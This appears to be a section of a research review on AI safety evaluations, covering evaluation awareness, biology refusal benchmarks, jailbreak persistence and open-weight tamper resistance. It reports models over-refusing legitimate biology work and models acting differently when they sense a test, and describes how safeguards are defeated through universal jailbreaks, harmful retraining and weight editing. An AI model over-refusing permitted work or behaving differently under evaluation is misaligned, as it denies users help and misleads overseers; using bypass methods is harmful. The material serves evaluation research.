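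The evidence that real models do this is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested also refused more and got inflated safety scores. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, but suppressing those features may have changed more than whether the model thought it was being tested.

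*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when a model says it is being tested, this has little effect on what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between detecting a test and changing behaviour, though it studied the behaviour in depth in just one model. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

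Most of this evidence concerns refusals and misconduct rather than ability, though scores on knowledge tests that count refusals as wrong answers reflect both. A model may also behave worse, rather than better, in a simulation if it recognises that nothing there is real, so evaluators can't correct for recognition by adding a margin to every score. For tests of ability, weak elicitation is the better-documented problem, and evaluators can reduce it by spending more.

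### Tests that mostly track general capability

Even a well-run test may add little if it mainly measures a model's overall capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic check for this problem. They combined chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single general capability score, using the weighting that best separated the models. They then compared each model's capability score with its results on safety tests. In every row below, a higher safety score means a safer result.

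| What a high score means | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| The model knows everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| It resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| It lacks hazardous biological knowledge (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general capability. Their main worry was that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They compared models from 2024 and earlier, but newer work has found similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, and some agreed more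 closely with capability tests than with each other. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared subject did.

For early warning, the WMDP row is the most relevant. Hazardous knowledge rose so closely with general capability that someone who already knew a model's general score would have learned little from its WMDP score. A partial correlation makes this precise. It measures how closely a test x follows an outcome y once general capability z is known:

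(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where r is the correlation between each pair. Suppose that a test has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, that capability has a correlation of 0.8 with some later harm, and that the test is related to the harm only through capability. The correlation between the test and the harm is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the test forecasts the harm rather well. But the top of the fraction is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, so the test adds nothing to a forecast based on capability alone.

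A test like this can still be a sound basis for precautions if capability drives the harm. It adds information to a general capability index when hazardous knowledge and general ability stop moving together. For example, unlearning can sharply lower a WMDP score, and a general index could easily fail to show the change. The test would also be the better guide if a developer trained a model heavily on virology, because the model could then have more hazardous knowledge than its general ability would suggest.

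Wang and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to agents. A combined score from two ordinary knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, and none of three safety tests detectably improved on it. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so it may have missed a useful improvement. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, did better at predicting a separate jailbreak test, with a correlation of 0.72 after the adjustment and a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which fits Apollo's advice to test something as close as possible to the behaviour of concern.

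### Predicting agents from cheap questions

Agent tests are expensive, so researchers have tried to predict their results from short questions. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) did this for four agent benchmarks, three on software and one on general research tasks, using 100 questions for each, chosen from 19 ordinary benchmarks. The researchers fitted a formula to 13 of 14 models, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and ranked two models correctly 84% of the time. Getting equally good estimates by running a random sample of the agent tasks cost about 100 times as much.

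The prediction error was smallest for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, at 2.1 points, but the predicted ranking of models was also the least accurate there, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This is probably because the models' scores were close together, so even a poor method could predict them with little error. Most of the questions chosen to predict this benchmark involved images, although the benchmark uses only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated leading models most sharply. The questions therefore worked as markers of a strong model, and a developer could improve a model's answers to them without improving its programming.

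Predicting the score of one left-out model is also easier than giving early warning. The other 13 models usually included some of similar strength, whereas early warning requires predicting what a model stronger than all of them can do. Song and colleagues accept that errors may grow for a model unlike those they used. *APTBench* (2025) comes closer to early warning because it tests base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Its scores followed the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified much more closely than scores on general benchmarks did. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on individual coding tasks from the model, the software around it and features of the task, which could show evaluators where an agent is likely to fail. These studies predict performance on useful work, and nobody has yet shown that the same methods reliably warn of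 a dangerous ability.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes a way to build the missing record of how well developers can predict their models' test results. Before a set of new tests was run, a regulator would describe them to the developer, which would have to predict whether its model would pass each one. Poor predictions would be a reason for more testing or stricter conditions on release. If passes and failures were equally likely, a developer would need at least 15 correct predictions out of 20 to show that it was doing better than guessing. But if the model passed 18 of the 20, a developer could score 90% by always predicting a pass, without understanding the model. Chan therefore suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that could not beat them would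 have little evidence that its own tests added anything to a rough estimate of general capability.

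## Tests of refusals and other safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model may have a dangerous ability, its case for release depends on safeguards. Tests of those safeguards measure whether the model's help reaches the person asking, which is the second stage in the chain from score to harm.

Commercial models have several layers of safeguards against misuse. Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Separate programs, called classifiers, screen what the user types and what the model writes, and can block either. The company can also ban accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and check customers' identities so that banned users can't open new accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and daily updates to block them. Most of these layers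 run on the company's servers, so they don't protect an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that further training can also undo such a model's refusals.

Safeguards can fail by allowing an answer to a hazardous request or by refusing a legitimate one. The second error, called over-refusal, hinders scientists. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who helped create one of the tests below, says of using frontier AI that "my daily experience is one of frustration". A refusal can also stop an automated project partway through.

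### BioTIER

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both errors in biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the test's 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | No general user |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers only |
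| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

A model's "refuse" score is the percentage of prompts in the first two tiers that it declines. Its "permit" score is the percentage in the third tier that it answers. The team, mostly from SecureBio, sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models. A panel of three models judged by majority vote whether each reply contained the requested content.

Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of Anthropic's models scored above 90%, but its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41%. The best scores from xAI and OpenAI in the first round were 80% and 76%. Google's Gemini 3 models scored around 50%, up from about 10% for the previous generation, and Mistral's models stayed near 10%. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, scored 47%.

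Most models had permit scores above 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refuse score but the lowest permit score, at 76.3%. Most of the harmless questions it refused had been deliberately written to be close to dangerous topics.

A model with a very high refuse score can still be weak on a particular theme. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. An attacker who needed help with only that theme would meet almost no refusals, whatever the model's average.

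### Scores that change after release

The researchers repeated the test on four models in July 2026, and SecureBio has since begun running it regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the first results of those regular runs, from October and November, which are in the last two rows of this table.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
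| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Little change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Little change |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Little change |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Little change |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Steady near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Slight rise, to about 99% |

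SecureBio attributes both autumn changes to blocking at the API, the connection through which outside software reaches a model. The companies had apparently changed their filters but not their models. Gemini's rise had a similar cause: none of its refusals came from the API in May, but almost all of them did by July. A refusal score therefore describes a service on a particular date, and a framework that uses the launch-day score may be relying on safeguards that no longer exist. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on each major way they offer a model, because the safeguards can differ, and that they reassess when new findings emerge.

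In one week, the percentage of harmless prompts that Opus 5.5 refused fell from 63% to 43%, while it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. The earlier, stricter filter had therefore added almost nothing to its refuse score. It had probably also blocked ordinary biology, because only 10 of the 24 harmless themes lie near the boundary. However, BioTIER doesn't test deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, multi-turn conversations, or languages other than English, and the stricter filter may have stopped some hazardous requests of those kinds.

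### Hazards hidden in the data

A user with bad intentions may not describe the project honestly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 46 tasks in which the request sounds ordinary but analysing the attached files would reveal a hazard. Another 61 tasks are routine analyses adapted from published research, many with alarming vocabulary. One concerns a snake toxin and resembles work on antivenoms.

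The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with software that lets it use files and tools, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate work more often than the dangerous work.

In most configurations, API filters blocked more tasks than the models declined. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that safeguards respond to the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. They also cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across configurations.

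The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If some companies are stricter than others, their models will refuse more tasks of both kinds, whatever sets off the refusals. The 16 configurations also include only ten models from four companies. The authors wrote the concealed tasks to avoid suspicious words, while many of the routine tasks contain them, so a filter that looks for such words will do particularly badly on the test. Real attackers may be less careful about their wording. The results show that such a filter is easy to mislead, but not how often it would fail in practice.

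A later result suggests that safeguards can do better. LatchBio found that an updated version of Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that refused more than half of the concealed hazards while answering more than half of the routine tasks. Almost all of its refusals came from the model's own reasoning. A filter that blocks a request immediately prevents the model from inspecting the files, so adding a strict filter can make the whole system worse at distinguishing concealed hazards from routine tasks.

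### Why one refusal rate is not enough

A program that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on hazardous requests and be useless. To rank models on both errors, researchers can use Youden's J:

J = (share of hazardous requests refused) − (share of legitimate requests refused).

A model that refuses everything or refuses at random has a J of 0, and a perfect model has a J of 1.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 19 models. It used 47 sets of three prompts, each set describing the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a worrying microbe, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused the most, about 95%, and would have ranked first by refusals alone. But a third of the prompts were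 benign, so it must have refused at least 84% of those, which limits its J to about 0.16.

A weakness of J is that it treats the two errors as equally important. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests are hazardous, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Its J is 0.98, which is excellent, but it blocks 9,999 legitimate requests along with 99 hazardous ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the 99 hazardous requests could have led to, which no refusal test measures.

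Researchers also have to decide which requests a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues gave their most sensitive prompts a legitimate research purpose, so a company could reasonably answer some of them for a verified scientist. They therefore wrote a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Seven models refused these every time, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 refused about 1% of the time. A low refusal rate on the main test doesn't show that these three models have good judgement about research.

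### Persistence

These benchmarks count each reply separately, but an attacker can keep trying. If safeguards block each attempt with probability q, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − qⁿ.

If safeguards stop 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts, that chance would fall to about 10%.

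Repeated attempts may not be independent, in which case persistence can help less or more than the formula implies. Suppose a filter always blocks 99% of hazardous questions and always misses the other 1%. It still blocks 99% of attempts on average, but someone who asks one randomly chosen question 100 times has only a 1% chance of getting an answer. Persistence can help more when people learn from each failure or find a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting around the safeguards that works on many different questions. Once they find one, most further attempts succeed, and anyone who learns the method can use it.

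In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by an early version of its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting answers to seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last, so their methods did not carry over perfectly from one question to another.

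Specialists can be much faster. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the people, questions and safeguards all differed, but it does show that estimates of the effort needed to jailbreak a model depend heavily on who is trying.

Companies can fix a weakness after finding it, but the fix sometimes blocks more harmless requests. In one experiment, Anthropic trained its classifiers on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The rate of mistaken blocks on one set of advanced science questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Even at a 0.53% success rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

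Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose that a company bans an account after five blocked requests, and that q is 0.99. Each account then has a 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% chance of getting an answer, so an attacker would need about 20 accounts on average. If each replacement takes a day to obtain, the bans add about 19 days. If identity checks raise this to a week, the bans add more than four months. But under the same rule, a biologist who asks 1,000 harmless questions and has 1% of them blocked by mistake would expect ten blocks and eventually a ban. A company that uses bans therefore needs a way to tell mistaken blocks from real attempts, such as human review.

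Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the whole system in time. Testers try to get answers to a realistic set of harmful requests. They keep their accounts, but whenever the company would have banned one, the evaluators add the time it would take to replace it. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The result feeds into the equation

P_after(r/Q + E) = P_before(r/Q).

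r is the number of requests an attacker needs answered, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E is the number of days the safeguards add. P is the probability of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 60 answers and would make two requests a day, so the work takes 30 days without safeguards. If safeguards add 90 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 120 days as they would have had after 30 without them. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 120, the safeguards cut the number who persist long enough by seven-eighths.

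This turns a refusal test into an estimate of risk, which a framework could use. But the figures for attackers' patience are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly says that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

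### Whether the answer would have helped

A refusal score is evidence of what users can get from a model through a monitored service. BioTIER counts any substantive reply to a hazardous prompt as a failure, even if the reply is wrong. A weak model that answers every prompt may therefore score far worse than a strong one that answers only occasionally, even though the strong model's few answers could be more dangerous. For this reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish test results both with and without safeguards.

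Some researchers grade the content of models' answers. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, reports on a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism. The testers asked models to help prepare terrorist activity, and almost a third of the responses offered meaningful help despite the models' safeguards. Grading answers comes closer to measuring harm than counting refusals does, but it is still a judgement about text and doesn't measure uplift.

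A small trial by Anthropic measured uplift, though only on a written plan. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours writing a plan to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

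The jailbreak probably made the model's answers much worse. In the public challenge, successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers than an unrestricted model on seven of the eight questions, although people had stopped as soon as an answer was good enough to pass. Counting successful bypasses can therefore overstate how much help attackers get. But the groups of eight were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may do less damage to the answers.

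### Where blocked users go

A refusal also prevents little if the user can get the same answer elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading closed models in July. Three of them together answered about 60% of the prompts, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, answered no others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones, and concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

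If a share s of blocked users switch to another model, and it gives them a fraction h of the help the first model would have given, the safeguards prevent 1 − sh of the help. For example, if half of the users switch and get 80% as much help, the safeguards prevent 60% of it. If everyone switches to an equally good model, the safeguards prevent none. Safeguards are therefore most valuable when a model can do something dangerous that no permissive model can, and they lose value as permissive models catch up.

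Anthropic's draft severity scale counts a jailbreak as severe only if it gives attackers more than they could already get, or greatly reduces the skill or time they need, according to SecurityBrief UK. For example, helping someone find a famous software flaw would have been very serious before the flaw was disclosed, but would add nothing today.

BioTIER shows that blocked users could switch, but not how many do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes one user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The refusal may have delayed or weakened the campaign, but did not stop it. The organisation behind the campaign was well resourced and had run many such operations before,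 so the case is a poor guide to what a lone novice would do.

Other evidence suggests that switching to a more permissive model is not always attractive. Google reports that some underground services advertise independent AI models for criminals but run on jailbroken commercial ones. If permissive models worked just as well, the sellers would have less reason to jailbreak commercial ones. Neither report gives a rate of switching. A company can't easily measure one from its own records, because it can see when a blocked user stops asking but not where that person goes next.

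## Experiments on tampering with open-weight models

A user blocked by one company can download an open-weight model and run it on a private or rented computer, where account bans have no effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

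Users can also change an open-weight model, and the developer cannot undo its release. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Evaluators of an open-weight model therefore need to know what it can do without its safeguards, and how hard those safeguards are to remove.

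*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release to test its capabilities. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on practical biology questions. Other leading open models of the time did about as well.

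People can tamper with a model by retraining it on harmful material, editing or deleting some of its weights, or altering its internal signals while it runs. Retraining on harmless data, merging two models, or compressing one to fit a smaller computer can also weaken safeguards by accident. Researchers have mostly studied retraining, and they usually measure an attack's length in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

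### TAR and its later tests

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a defence called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates short retraining attacks and adjusts the weights so that such attacks recover less of the model's hazardous knowledge. The training also tries to preserve the model's other abilities.

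The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology knowledge, and the TAR model scored 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Across 26 kinds of retraining attack, the TAR model averaged only 35.2%, while models with four other defences rose back to between 61% and 66%. TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but the best run of each attack raised the WMDP score above 60%, close to the undefended model's. Small changes to the attack's settings made it succeed consistently.

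A determined attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so an average over attacks is the wrong summary of what such an attacker can achieve.

Qi and colleagues also found more damage than the original tests had shown. The TAR model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" They report that TAR's developers had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the final version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds. Casper and colleagues think independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most for any defence of this kind.

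Qi and colleagues suggest that ratings for burglar-resistant safes are a better model for such claims. One widely used rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar statement about an AI model would name the attack methods and budget that its safeguards withstood, and a risk framework could compare these with the methods and budgets expected of the attackers it covers.

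### TamperBench

Developers had tested their defences against different attacks, so the results were hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models with up to about 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

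The researchers kept the settings that produced the highest harm score while reducing the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. Without that limit, an attack could appear to succeed even if the resulting model complied with every request but was too impaired to be of much use. When they maximised harm scores alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

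Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller follow-up, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more resistant than one with 8 billion. The same type of attack raised their scores to 0.93 and 0.83, respectively.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. TAR arguably did slightly better than the rest, though the results don't support a strict ranking. It lowered the average harm score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left harm scores within 0.04 of those with no defence on the two models for which the researchers give that comparison. CTRL and T-Vaccine had the worst trade-off, because they destroyed most of the Llama models'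 general ability and still left harm scores of at least 0.70.

TAR's small advantage is also doubtful. The TAR model its developers released scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Legitimate users would therefore get a much weaker assistant, as would an attacker who broke the defense.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When only 2% of the retraining data was harmful and the attack lasted at most 64 steps, a tuned version of Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. That level of protection could help a company that retrains a model on its own records without noticing a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't stop someone who set out to remove the safeguards.

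### A score for the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, track a model throughout an attack of 500 steps instead of testing it only before and after. At each checkpoint they calculate

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall result is the area under the curve of these scores. Dividing the area by the number of steps gives the average score during the attack, which appears to be the scale of the published results.

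Suppose evaluators test two invented models at three checkpoints:

| Step | Model A: safety × capability | Model B: safety × capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
| 250 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under model A's curve is 250 × (0.45 + 0.42)/2 + 250 × (0.42 + 0.18)/2 = 183.75. Dividing by 500 steps gives an average of about 0.37. The same calculation gives model B about 0.32, so model A ranks higher. Yet after the attack, model A answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly and model B 50%, so an attacker who finishes the attack would prefer model A.

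Dahlgren and Muhamed defend the average by arguing that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They are right, and the difference would matter to a framework if the extra steps discouraged attackers. But Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that price, 350 extra steps hardly change who can carry out an attack.

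Multiplying by capability creates a different problem. It makes sense to penalise a defence that destroys capability before an attack, when capability benefits legitimate users, but after a malicious attack the remaining capability benefits the attacker. A model that became useless when retrained for harm would get a low score, even though some defences are designed to achieve this. For a framework, the least effort an attacker needs to obtain a model that is both compliant and capable would be more useful than the average. TamperBench comes closer to this because it searches for the most harmful result that leaves the model's abilities mostly intact.

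The published TamperTest results still show bad trade-offs between safety and capability. Among 11 models, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored highest, at 0.358, and a TAR model scored lowest, at about 0.15. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, although a model that guessed would get about 0.75. The TAR model was probably failing to give usable answers, which fits its average capability of 0.144.

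Small differences in the ranking mean little because each test used only 100 questions. For example, a Llama model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and a similar undefended one scored 0.316. An accuracy of 70% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### Tampering without retraining

Many defences are designed on the assumption that an attacker will retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two simple methods that require no retraining in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). One edits the weights directly, and the other manipulates the beginning of the model's reply. They applied both to models protected by TAR or by SEAM, a defence designed to make a model lose its general abilities if someone retrains it for harm.

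The headline result is that harmful compliance rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Editing the weights was usually much more effective than manipulating the reply. For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the percentages of harmful prompts that succeeded before and after editing were:

| Set of harmful prompts | SEAM before | SEAM after | TAR before | TAR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
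| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

With TAR, 29% of HarmBench prompts succeeded before any attack, so the headline's "below 10%" does not hold in that case. The TAR results are also less reliable than the SEAM results, because another table in the same paper lists TAR's HarmBench figure after editing as 77% instead of 33%.

The figures after editing are for a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a prompt as successful if any variant worked. A single variant chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of AdvBench prompts against SEAM, but the variant that worked best on other prompts succeeded on 84%. On HarmBench, one variant chosen this way succeeded on only 8%, while five succeeded on 90%. The high figures are therefore a fair indication of the risk, since an attacker needs only a modest search.

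SEAM makes retraining backfire, but it doesn't stop attacks that involve no retraining. The hazardous knowledge remains in the model, so an attacker can edit the model to suppress its refusals. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist this kind of editing. On one Llama model, this cut the success rate of editing from 99% to 65% but did nothing against retraining, which still succeeded 77% of the time. Combining it with TAR gave success rates of 67% for editing and 43% for retraining, so both attacks still often worked.

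*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three other models, including one whose developers had built safety into its initial training. A good score on a retraining test is therefore weak evidence of a model's overall tamper resistance.

### Keeping hazardous material out of training

If safeguards fail because the knowledge is still in the model, a developer could try to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for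 training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted retraining on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 of the 550 billion in the models' original training. This resistance is far stronger than any defence in TamperBench achieved, but TamperBench did not test filtered models, so the comparison relies on results from different tests.

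The filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments could still answer questions about relevant material when the prompt included it. Another defence, circuit breaking, helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. Filtering might therefore be a small obstacle to an attacker who has a search tool and knows enough to find the right papers, but a much larger one to an attacker who doesn't know what to look for. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject are also worse at researching it.

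Filtering may also work less well in other settings. The unfiltered model in the experiment scored only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, far below current frontier models, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They interpret the research as showing that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Cybersecurity is especially hard because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps a defender protect it.

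### What tamper resistance predicts

None of these studies compares a model's tamper resistance with later misuse, so it is unknown how well tamper resistance predicts misuse. The results still affect a risk estimate. In the invented example at the start, the probability that the help got past the safeguards was 0.4. If attackers can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, that probability should be close to 1, which raises the probability of harm from 12 in 10,000 to about 30 in 10,000. Keeping the risk low then depends on the other stages.

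How much tampering matters depends on what the model can do. TamperBench's harm score measures whether an answer is compliant, specific and convincing, but an answer can be all three and still be wrong. A small model with a harm score of 0.9 may give an attacker nothing beyond what a search engine would. To judge the danger, evaluators need to remove a model's safeguards and then run the knowledge, agent and human uplift tests described in earlier sections.

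Tamper resistance, like a hosted model's refusals, prevents little misuse once an equally capable model with weak safeguards is available. It is therefore most useful in a model that is more capable than other open-weight models.

Open models also tend to catch up with closed ones fairly quickly. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models were six to 12 months behind, and Zhang reports the same range from Epoch AI. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the gap at only about four months. On some tasks the gap has been smaller still. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks.

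Even if open models trail closed ones by six to 12 months, that leaves little time to respond to a discovery about closed models. Active Site's laboratory trial was published about eight months after its first session. If another trial took as long and found that closed models gave novices substantial help, open models of similar ability could be available before the results came out, or within a few months afterwards.

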